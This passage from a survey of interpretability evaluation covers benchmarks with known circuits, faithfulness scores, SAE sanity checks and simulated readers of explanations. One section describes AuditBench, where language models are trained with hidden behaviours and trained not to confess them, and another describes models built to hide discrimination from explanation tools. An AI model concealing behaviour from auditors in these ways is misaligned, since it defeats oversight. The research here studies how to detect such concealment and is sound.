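Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the program first marks each token as x or not (1, 0, 0, 1), then averages the marks up to each position (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2). Tracr compiles it in six steps:

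1. Draw the program as a graph, in which the tokens feed the marks and the marks feed the fractions.
2. List every value each variable can take. The marks can be 0 or 1, and with at most three tokens the fractions can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. Translate each operation separately. Marking looks at one token at a time, so it becomes an MLP. Averaging combines several positions, so it becomes an attention head.
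4. Assign the parts to layers so that the marks are ready before the head averages them.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled network has four layers because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention. The first and last layers do nothing, so a sound circuit-finding method should return the first MLP and the second attention layer.

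However, compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never store several variables in overlapping directions, as trained networks are thought to do. A method could do well on compiled networks by exploiting these differences.

### Training a network to contain a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *InterpBench* by training larger networks to imitate compiled ones, component by component. They assigned each component of the compiled network to one in the larger network, leaving some of the larger network's components spare, and then trained the larger network to meet three conditions.

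Suppose the program computes 3x + 2. On the input x = 1, the network must output 5. If the researcher runs it on x = 1 but replaces the activation of the component that carries x with its activation on x = 4, the output must change to 14, as it would in the program. If the researcher swaps the activation of a spare component in the same way, the output must stay at 5. Gupta and colleagues added this last condition to an existing training method. Without it, spare components often affected the output, so the supposed circuit was not the whole mechanism.

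The benchmark has 86 of these networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a circuit from earlier research. Gupta and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on the 16 main ones, scoring how well each method separated the true connections from the rest (AUC). The methods included:

- ACDC, which removes connections in turn and keeps those whose removal matters
- Subnetwork Probing (SP), which learns which components it can switch off
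- Edge Attribution Patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients
- EAP-IG, which does the same with integrated gradients.

ACDC clearly beat SP (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC result was better than a randomly chosen SP result about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, based partly on circuits researchers had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. Plain EAP did poorly, while EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but a test on so few small networks could easily miss a moderate difference.

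The training may also have put some methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks met the conditions on every validation example. SP and EAP depend on gradients, so their low scores may not carry over to ordinary networks.

### Scoring a circuit when the true one is unknown

For ordinary networks, researchers usually keep the circuit, replace the activations of everything else, and check whether the network still behaves the same way. There are three common replacements:

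- **Zero replacement** sets the activations to zero.
- **Mean replacement** uses their average over many inputs.
- **Resampling** uses the activations from another input, the donor.

These resemble the replacement values for inputs and cause similar trouble. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define a circuit's faithfulness score as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures the behaviour, N is the whole network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the whole network on this measure.

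Suppose a network computes f = 3·x1 + 2·x2·x3 by adding the outputs of two components, A, which computes 3·x1, and B, which computes 2·x2·x3. The proposed circuit is A alone, and the input is (1,1,1,1). Each of x1, x2 and x3 is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, so A averages 1.5 and B averages 0.5.

| Replacement | Everything replaced | Circuit kept, B replaced | Whole network | Faithfulness |
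|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Resampling from (0,0,1,0) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Resampling from (0,1,1,0) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

The last donor has the same x2 and x3 as the input, so B's output does not change and A accounts for the whole difference. Mueller and colleagues note that the choice of donor largely defines the task. A circuit that scores 1.0 with donors that change only x1 explains how the network uses x1, but it may not explain much else.

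### MIB's two tracks

The MIB benchmark applies such scores to several methods, models and tasks. One task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, in this case Mary. The others are arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

In the first track, each method ranks the network's connections, and Mueller and colleagues score the faithfulness of circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of them. The area under the faithfulness curve (CPR) rewards circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and 1 (CMD) penalises any departure from the network's behaviour, including doing the task better than the network. For example, a method whose circuits score 0, 0.6 and 1 at 0%, 50% and 100% of the connections has a CPR of 0.55 and a CMD of 0.45.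 If the middle circuit instead scores 1.4 because it leaves out components that hinder the task, CPR rises to 0.95 but CMD stays at 0.45.

EAP-IG did best overall. MIB also includes one InterpBench-style network trained to contain a known IOI circuit, which allows a comparison between CMD and the right answer:

| Method | Known circuit: AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2, IOI: CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, IOI: CMD |
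|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact resampling of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The two measures agree only loosely. Information flow routes, a method that makes no interventions, recovers the known circuit as well as one version of EAP-IG but has far worse CMD scores. Measuring every connection exactly gives the best CMD on GPT-2 but does worse than random on the known circuit, though Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples.

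Mueller and colleagues also conclude that searching with resampling finds better circuits than searching with mean replacement. But CMD itself uses resampling, so it favours methods that search in the same way, as they partly acknowledge. On the known circuit, mean replacement did slightly better. One known circuit is not enough to show which method is better, but its column is the only one in which the score does not depend on a replacement.

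The second track tests claims about concepts. The researcher states a hypothesis about how the network solves a task, such as adding two-digit numbers by carrying the one. If part of the activations represents the carry, then copying that part from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted output.

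The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions that best fit the hypothesis. On the easier science questions with the model Gemma-2, the figures for the position of the correct answer among the choices were:

| What the researcher swaps | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 76% | 88% |
| Selected neurons | 63% | 80% |
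| Selected SAE directions | 54% | 70% |
| The whole activation vector | 43% | 74% |

SAE directions were generally no better than neurons (the individual numbers in the activations), and here their best layer was worse than swapping the whole activation. DAS has an advantage because it trains on the same score that MIB reports. It also needs the hypothesis in advance, while an SAE is trained without one. The results are therefore evidence against using SAEs to locate a known concept, but they do not test whether SAEs can suggest concepts nobody had thought of.

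No method found the carry in Gemma-2, where results were at chance, and the evidence in Llama-3.1 was weak. Either these models do not carry the one, or they represent the carry in a way these methods cannot detect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results on this track. Such methods can also fit a wrong hypothesis more easily, so testing them on a network with random weights would be a useful negative control.

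### When faithfulness prefers the wrong circuit

A faithfulness score should at least rank a good circuit above a damaged copy. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four tasks with previously published circuits and on ten InterpBench networks whose circuits are known. They made same-sized altered copies of each circuit by replacing some of its components with others from outside it.

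They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the whole network's. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the network. A comparison counts as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matches the network's answer less often. The table shows how often this happened when they compared the original circuit with its altered copies.

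| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8 of 180 (4%) | 61 of 180 (34%) | 7 of 180 (4%) |
| Greater-Than | 3 of 180 (2%) | 3 of 180 (2%) | 100 of 180 (56%) |
| Docstring | 13 of 150 (9%) | 21 of 150 (14%) | 44 of 150 (29%) |
| Acronym | 7 of 120 (6%) | 19 of 120 (16%) | 7 of 120 (6%) |
| Ten InterpBench tasks | 50 of 1,769 (3%) | 84 of 1,769 (5%) | 539 of 1,769 (30%) |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a year that must be later than another year in the prompt. The original circuit gives a valid ending 99.7% of the time, and copies with half their components replaced do so 56% of the time on average. Zero replacement still misranked the circuits in 26 of the 30 comparisons between the original and such copies, while mean replacement and resampling misranked them in none.

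Errors sometimes decreased as damage increased. On IOI, mean replacement misranked 25 of 30 comparisons when 5% of the components had changed, but none when half had changed.

The second measure also uses resampling, so resampling had an advantage in this comparison. The InterpBench networks allow a check without this problem because their true circuits are known. In one of them, copies with three quarters of their connections replaced gave the network's answer only 11% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the true circuit. Zero replacement still scored all 30 copies above the true circuit.

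One likely reason is that the training allows spare components to contribute a constant. In the earlier example, the circuit might compute 3x while a spare component always adds 2. Resampling that component preserves the 2, but setting it to zero removes the 2, so the true circuit gives wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues had already found that setting spare components to zero affected these networks, while replacing them with their mean did not.

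Changing how the outputs are compared doesn't solve the problem. With zero replacement, comparing all the output probabilities misranked 7 of 180 comparisons for IOI and 100 of 180 for Greater-Than. Comparing only the raw scores of right and wrong answers misranked 142 for IOI and 17 for Greater-Than.

Geng and colleagues also compared circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a version of SP that works on connections. On the four language-model tasks, resampling misranked between 13% and 24% of pairs found by the same method, compared with about half for random ranking. These errors were much less serious than those from zero replacement. In the misranked pairs, the circuit ranked higher gave the network's answer only one or two percentage points less often on average.

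They attribute the errors to the unfamiliar signals that a circuit's components receive when everything around them is replaced. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that, when restored, corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. This supports their account, but they tried up to 50 sets per case, and they point out that the restored signals may supply information the circuit would not compute itself. It would help to know how often the same search reverses a correct ranking.

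Circuits that researchers worked out by hand are not safe reference explanations either. The published Docstring circuit, which completes documentation in Python code, matched the model's answer only 34% of the time in this test, and three of the four automated methods did slightly better on average. Reports of a circuit's faithfulness should therefore also include how often it matches the model's answers on new prompts.

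### SAEs tested on features that researchers invented

Researchers usually judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations. But an SAE can do this well without finding the true features, because different sets of directions can produce the same activations. Suppose the true features are (1,0) and (0,1), and an SAE learns (1,1) and (1,−1) instead. It can still reconstruct the activation (3,1) exactly, as 2·(1,1) + 1·(1,−1).

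To find out whether this happens in practice, researchers generate activations from directions they have chosen. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, where each activation is built from about 20 of them. The SAEs had a dictionary of 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data. The score is the cosine similarity between each true direction and the nearest learned one, which is 1 for a perfect match. Random directions would score about 0.34, because there are so many that one is always fairly close to each true direction.

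Three types of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) accounted for 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true features. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. SAEs can therefore recover most of the true features, but measuring reconstruction alone would not reveal a failure to do so.

Random, independent directions may be harder or easier to recover than those in a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark in which features are correlated and some are subtypes of others. It reproduces several problems seen with SAEs on language models, including good reconstruction with poor features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose directions more flexibly, could improve their reconstruction on this benchmark by exploiting overlap between features, without learning the true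 ones.

The same data can be used to check whether benchmark scores are reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an experiment with 35 SAEs, covering five types at seven levels of sparsity, trained on 200 million samples. The data contain 16,384 true features, and each SAE has room for 4,096. The experiment also includes three damaged SAEs, two with randomised weights and one with shuffled directions, and a perfect one made from the first 4,096 true features. A benchmark score that measures whether an SAE has found the true features must place the perfect SAE near the top and the damaged ones near the bottom.

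Even a correct direction may not mean the same thing in every kind of text. Lee and colleagues cite a direction linked to a chatbot's refusals that was found with chat-formatted text and failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Tests on synthetic activations with a fixed set of features cannot detect this failure.

### Planted behaviours

Researchers can also train a language model to have a hidden behaviour without specifying the mechanism that produces it. In these auditing games, an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is tries to identify it. Researchers judge a tool by how much better the investigator does with it than without it.

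*AuditBench* (2026) includes 56 language models with planted behaviours, some subtle and some overt, and an AI agent to investigate them. The models were trained not to disclose these behaviours, so asking about them directly may not work.

In this benchmark, interpretability tools sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with tools that only send the model prompts and read its answers. The most effective of these used other language models to write varied prompts. Some tools that did well when tested alone did not improve the agent's results. The agent may ignore or misread a useful clue from a tool, so a poor result in an auditing game does not show that the tool's output was false.

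Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. Models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour, and training models more effectively not to confess made audits harder still. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also uses auditing games, notes that it is unclear whether improvements on planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

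A model may not consistently show the behaviour planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models passed a check for this, with criteria fixed in advance. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, a model had to show it more than half the time and at least 20 percentage points more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B, allowing for sampling error.

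If a method fails to find a behaviour in the other six models, the cause could be the model rather than the method, just as an attribution method can score poorly because the model did not learn the planted rule. The paper's own method, which retrains a small part of the model, worked on all seven models that passed. Seven is a small sample, since a method that works on 65% of such models would still succeed on all seven about 5% of the time.

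### Do known answers tell us about frontier models?

In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks such as InterpBench and MIB are too controlled to contribute much to understanding the most capable models. Each network in InterpBench, for instance, runs one small algorithm. MIB is less artificial than they suggest, since it includes real school science questions and a model with eight billion parameters, but its tasks are still much simpler than the hardest reasoning that current models do.

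They propose a competition on olympiad mathematics instead. Entrants are given a problem that a model has solved, and must predict from the model's behaviour and internals whether it will also solve altered versions, for example with different numbers. The organisers can check the prediction by running the model on them, so nobody needs to know the true mechanism. In their early trials, a classifier that read the model's activations was right 58% of the time and one based on the model's confidence as it worked was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

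This tests whether internal signals are useful on difficult tasks, but not whether an explanation is true. A classifier could predict failures well from the model's confidence without identifying anything about how the model reasons. An accurate account of the mechanism might predict them poorly if it covers only part of what determines the answer.

Researchers need a known answer to say that an explanation is wrong, or that a score has ranked the wrong explanation higher. It would have been much harder to show on a frontier model that zero replacement scores damaged circuits above true ones. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in their small networks will not give faithful results on the largest models. This is a reasonable presumption, but a method might fail on those networks for reasons that don't apply elsewhere, such as their small gradients. Before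 rejecting a method on this basis, researchers should check whether it also fails on known circuits built in another way, such as those compiled by Tracr.

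## Replacing the human participant with a model

If an explanation contains useful information, anyone who reads it should get better at some task, such as predicting the model's output. Researchers can test this with a program instead of a person. The simulated users in Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 paper followed fixed rules. Most later simulated users learn from examples how to use an explanation, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what a reader would do with it.

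The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task that a participant might do and that has a checkable answer.
2. Decide what the simulated reader sees, such as the input, the explanation and perhaps the model's output.
3. Train or prompt the reader with the explanation, and separately without it.
4. Compare the accuracy of the two versions on new cases.

A third version, which gets random explanations, serves as a negative control.

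### SimEvals

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) built SimEvals, a general tool of this kind. They designed it to screen explanations before a human study, which can usually test only a few methods.

The simulated reader, or agent, is a small neural network. For a record with ten features, it receives the ten values followed by the ten importance scores. If a question concerns many records, the network encodes each one, adds up the encodings and bases its answer on the sum. Chen and colleagues trained agents on up to 1,000 questions and tested them on 250 new ones.

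They tried three tasks. In the first, the agent predicts a model's output for a person in census data, and the human results come from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal (2020). In the second, the agent decides whether raising one feature would raise the output. Human participants answered this as a question about furniture, with height and length as the features and price as the output. In the third, the agent has to detect an error in the training data, where someone has replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age.

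For the furniture and data-error tasks, Chen and colleagues ran their own studies, each with 80 crowd workers divided among four conditions. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. The agent's figures below are for the largest amount of data in each task.

| Task | Information shown | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
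| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Anchors explains an output with a rule, a set of conditions under which the output almost always stays the same. A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, and the explanation is the values of those curves. Because the GAM is also the model being explained, the GAM rows differ from the other rows in both the model and the explanation.

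In the two new studies, the explanations that gave the agent a large lead also gave people a statistically significant one. Small differences between agents did not carry over to people. On the furniture task, for example, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. The best method also depended on the task. LIME was the most useful explanation for the furniture task but the least useful for finding the data error.

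The furniture result arises because one of the functions behind the prices has the form 30 + (x1 − a)² − (x2 − b)², where a and b vary from model to model. If b is 12.5, a small increase in x2 raises the output at x2 = 11.5 and lowers it at x2 = 13.5. LIME fits a line to the model's behaviour near the record, so its coefficient for x2 should be positive at 11.5 and negative at 13.5.

The Shapley value of x2 is instead the term −(x2 − b)² minus its average, which is −8.33 when x2 is spread evenly between 7.5 and 17.5. The term is −1 at both points, so the Shapley value is 7.33 at both and doesn't show which way the price would move.

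### Information that people do not extract

The agent's accuracy shows whether the information is present in what participants see, but not whether a person would find it. On the data-error task, the agent reached 76% with LIME, so the explanations contained some evidence of the error, but people with the same explanations scored 48%. Results also varied widely between people on the furniture task, where the standard deviation among workers who saw LIME was 28 percentage points because many learned to use the scores and others didn't.

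The wording of instructions can change how participants interpret an explanation. In a pilot, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive importance score means the measurement contributes to a high price. Many concluded that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more, the inference that fails for the Shapley values above. In the final instructions, the researchers included less about the scores so that participants would learn from feedback. Participants in the pilots also struggled with three or more features, whereas an agent with enough training data may benefit from the extra detail.

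A low score is more informative than a high one. If a network cannot learn to use an explanation from 1,000 examples, a person who sees only 15 is unlikely to, at least with tabular data. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not hold in domains where people still learn better than machines. They also advise testing faithfulness separately, because an agent can learn to use any consistent signal, including one that misrepresents the model.

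### Explanations that give away the answer

A simulated reader can also succeed because the explanation contains the answer, a problem called leakage. In Hase and Bansal's study, the LIME explanation included the prediction of LIME's own linear model, which was often the output participants had to predict. Chen and colleagues therefore trained agents on the LIME weights alone as well. With 16 training examples, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.3%, below the 89.2% for Anchors. With 1,000 examples, accuracy was 96.3%, again above Anchors. The gap at 16 examples is within the margin of error, but part of LIME's lead probably came from the included prediction.

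Leakage is harder to avoid when explanations are sentences. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that human-written explanations give away the answer about 85% of the time for a set of commonsense questions and 97% of the time for a set of sentence pairs. They don't regard leakage as a fault, but they wanted to measure what else an explanation contributes.

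Their simulated reader is T5, a language model that they trained to predict another model's output. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that T5 could also work from one of them alone. An explanation counts as leaking if T5 predicts the output correctly from the explanation alone. The score, LAS, is then:

LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

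Each gain is the accuracy with both the input and the explanation, minus the accuracy with the input alone.

Suppose a model decides 100 loan applications, and 80 of its explanations amount to "I refused this loan" or "I approved this loan".

| Explanations | Number | Right from application alone | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give away the decision | 80 | 60 | 80 | +25 points |
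| Do not | 20 | 10 | 9 | −5 points |

Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 89%, but LAS is only (25 − 5)/2 = 10 points. Even LAS overstates how much the explanations help, because the whole gain comes from those that restate the decision, and the others made the predictions slightly worse. Reporting the two gains separately would show this difference.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note that LAS fails in extreme cases. If all 100 explanations restate the decision, the group of explanations that don't is empty and LAS is undefined. If 99 restate it and the last one happens to correct a wrong prediction, the two groups' gains are 29 and 100 points and LAS is about 65.

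In more ordinary cases, the adjustment does change the conclusions. On the commonsense questions, one model's explanations let T5 predict 92.3% of its outputs, compared with 90.1% for explanations written by people. But the LAS scores were −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human-written ones.

To check T5 against human readers, three of the authors did the same task on 600 examples. Their results matched T5's on leakage in 78% of cases, but much less often on whether an explanation helped. Of the 159 explanations that turned a wrong T5 prediction into a right one, only 50 did the same for the readers. Another 104 made no difference to them, often because they had already predicted the output correctly from the input. Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations. The ratings did not correlate well with LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was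 whether T5 could predict the output from the explanation alone.

### Withholding the explanation during the test

Pruthi and colleagues deal with leakage by removing the explanations before the test. They compare their method to studying an admissions committee's past decisions and reasons, then predicting its decisions on new applications without seeing any reasons. A "student" model trains on a "teacher" model's outputs and explanations, then predicts the teacher's outputs from new inputs alone. An explanation that merely encodes the answer should not help the student on the test.

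Their main experiment used film reviews. The teacher was BERT, a language model, and each explanation highlighted 10% of the words in a review. A student with attention could learn to attend to the highlighted words, and any student could learn to predict them as an extra task. One control encoded the teacher's output in the position of the highlights, marking the first tenth of a review if the output was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. The table shows how often two of the students matched the teacher.

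| Highlights during training | BERT student, attention training, 1,000 reviews | BiLSTM student, extra task, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| Position encodes the answer | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the position control does no better than having no explanations. This is true for the BERT student, which the control harmed, but the BiLSTM student gained 6.3 points from it, slightly more than from LIME. Random highlights also added 4.7 points, so much of the BiLSTM student's gain must come from having an extra task to learn rather than from information the highlights carry about the teacher. Comparing attention highlights with random ones gives a fairer estimate of their value, which is 2.3 points here, rather than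 the 7.0 points gained over no explanations.

The test does respond to explanation quality in a simpler case. Pruthi and colleagues randomly unmarked increasing numbers of words in passages that people had marked in film reviews. The student's accuracy fell as they unmarked more words, with a correlation of −0.72.

This ranking differs from the one removal tests give. LIME scored best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the same teacher, but was among the weaker methods for most students. Pruthi and colleagues attribute its removal scores to the built-in advantage noted earlier.

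They also tried the test on people. Thirty crowd workers each saw 60 reviews, 40 of them with explanations, and predicted the teacher's output on the other 20. Workers who had seen random highlights averaged 75% accuracy, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. With ten people per group, none of the differences was statistically significant. The student models needed hundreds or thousands of explained reviews to show differences of a few points, so a person who has read 40 may not have learned enough for the test to detect.

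### AXE: a reader that sees only the top features

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AXE, the earlier test that scored explanations naming x1 and x4 equally. AXE uses a much simpler reader. For each record, it takes the n features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the k records most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output from the model's outputs on those neighbours. The score is the share of records for which this prediction is right.

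Rawal and colleagues offer AXE as an alternative to both reference explanations and tests of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. They object that a fixed reference ignores differences between records or models. Agreement measures that compare only order and sign also give any explanation the same score for very different models, such as one with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01 and another with coefficients of 0.02 and 0.01.

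The objection applies to the coefficients OpenXAI uses. It is weaker against references calculated from the model's response to an intervention on each record, because these references vary with both the record and the model.

Like other critics, the AXE paper argues that the choice of altered inputs largely determines which explanation method scores best on a sensitivity test. Its example has four clusters of records, centred on (2,2), (−2,2), (−2,−2) and (2,−2), and a model that outputs 1 when x1 is positive. For the record at (2,2), small changes to either feature leave the output at 1, so a sensitivity test cannot show which feature matters. Large changes reveal the effect of x1 but produce points between the clusters, where there are few real records. AXE uses only real records. Those with similar x1 values all have an output of 1, so an explanation that names x1 scores well, while those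 with similar x2 values are split between 1 and 0.

Their main experiment concerns explanations that hide discrimination. They used ten models whose decisions depend on a protected feature, such as race or sex, but which hide this from LIME or SHAP using the form of cheating described earlier. For each model they wrote one set of explanations that named the protected feature and others that named an irrelevant one.

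AXE scored the true explanation higher than the false one for all ten models, giving the true explanations 0.96 to 1.00 and the false ones 0.68 to 0.77. OpenXAI's PGI score, which adds noise to the top features, failed to do so for three of the ten models, and PGU, which adds noise to the unimportant features, failed for seven.

The result shows that AXE withstands this cheating, but the test was easy. On real records, each model's output depends only on the protected feature, so a reader given this feature can hardly fail.

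AXE may do worse when a model combines several features, because it gives high scores to features that predict the output whether or not the model uses them. Suppose a model approves applicants who pass at least two of three checks, and half of all applicants pass each check, independently. A fourth feature, which the model ignores, matches its decision 90% of the time. With n = 1 and many neighbours, an explanation that names one of the checks scores 0.75, and one that names the ignored feature scores 0.90. If one of the checks depended on race, the explanation that concealed this would score higher than one that named the check. With n = 3, the three checks together would predict every decision, but an auditor may not know how many features a model uses.

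AXE scores for a single record also need caution when k is small. In a diabetes prediction example with five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. The score can only change in steps of 0.2, so SHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients is a difference of one neighbour.

### Scoring descriptions of neurons and features

Explanations of a network's internal parts are often short descriptions, such as "this neuron responds to the names of fruit". *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to score them automatically. One language model receives passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes a description. Another receives only the description and new text, and predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

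Here is a small case with two competing descriptions of one neuron:

| | Apple | sells | phones | not | pears | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "technology companies and products" | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Predicted from "fruit" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.26 |

Both descriptions fit "Apple", but "phones" and "pears" distinguish between them, so the choice of text matters. A description that is too broad predicts activity where the neuron is inactive. Passages chosen only because the neuron is active will not reveal this error.

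Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller language model. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8. Other researchers have since applied similar scoring to features found by sparse autoencoders.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) added a negative control in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on versions with random weights, then scored descriptions of the features from both. The scores were often similar, although the random networks had learned nothing from text.

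This is probably because a random network still responds differently to different tokens. Such a network can have a feature that is active only on the word "apple", and a description of that feature will predict its activations very well. A high score therefore shows that someone can describe when a feature is active, but not that training produced the feature or that the network uses it.

The features of trained networks may still be meaningful, since the same score can arise for different reasons. Heap and colleagues recommend running the random control routinely and measuring how abstract the features are. A feature that responds to many expressions of the same idea would be better evidence of learning than one tied to a single word. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders with some parts fixed at random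 values scored nearly as well on interpretability as fully trained ones, so the scores are also doubtful evidence of what an autoencoder has learned.

### Language models as participants

A language model can also take a participant's place without special training, because it can read the same instructions and explanations as a person. *ConSim* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models this way to test concept-based explanations of a classifier's decisions. Some sets contained 500 concepts, so the prompts include only concepts above an importance threshold and group them into four levels of importance. The paper presents these simulated users as an approximation that can justify investing in a human study, not as a replacement for one.

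De Bona and colleagues (2024) repeated a human study of two kinds of explanation, using seven language models instead of human participants. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but agreement varied with the model and with settings such as whether it retained earlier questions. A researcher who tries only one model in one configuration cannot tell how much the result depends on that choice.

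Simulated participants can be too accurate. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), which deals with behavioural experiments in general, cites earlier work by Aher and colleagues that reproduced classic effects with language models but also found this "hyper-accuracy distortion". It could bias a study of explanations in either direction. A very capable simulated participant may extract information from an explanation that people would miss, or may predict the output so well without the explanation that the explanation can add little.

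A language model may also be better than people at predicting other language models. Hase and colleagues saw signs of this in their experiment with T5, where human readers were better at predicting people's answers and T5 was better at predicting another model's. The difference averaged 13 percentage points.

Leakage remains a risk when the model being explained writes its own justification. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), the prompt for one type of explanation instructs the model to answer a yes/no question and end its justification by repeating the answer. Anyone asked to predict that answer could copy it and ignore the reasoning. The paper studies counterfactual simulatability, the ability to predict the model's answers to altered questions, so the original answer is less useful. But if 70% of the answers stay the same, a reader who always copies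 the original one will still be right 70% of the time. A simulated participant that only copies would therefore be a useful control.

The 28 volunteers in this study were all university students, and 22 of them used language models regularly or often. Even if a language model's results matched theirs, that would not show whether the model could stand in for people with less experience.

Simulated participants may be more reliable for finding faults in a study's design than for predicting its result. *UnexpectedParrots* generates 50 simulated participants with different biographies and examines their reasoning to check whether they understand a question as the researcher intended. Such a pilot might have caught the misleading definition of importance scores in the furniture task. The SimEvals agent could not have caught it because it was not given the instructions.

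## Whether the scores predict what human studies find

A score can measure the faithfulness of explanations well without predicting how well people do with them, and the reverse is also possible. For the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", the faithful explanation should score higher on a removal test, but overlap with annotators' words would better predict which explanation readers find convincing. Researchers therefore need to test a metric separately for each purpose.

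### Repeatability and agreement between metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) began systematic testing of faithfulness metrics in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They borrowed their methods from psychology, where researchers check that a questionnaire gives consistent results before asking what it measures. They tested whether a metric ranks explanation methods in the same order on different images, ranks images in the same order for different methods, and agrees with other metrics of the same property. They judged two common removal scores unreliable.

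An inconsistent metric is a poor guide to which of two explanations of a particular image is better. However, its scores may vary because the method explains some images better than others. Consistency is also weak evidence that a metric measures faithfulness, since the file size of a heat map is perfectly repeatable and has nothing to do with faithfulness.

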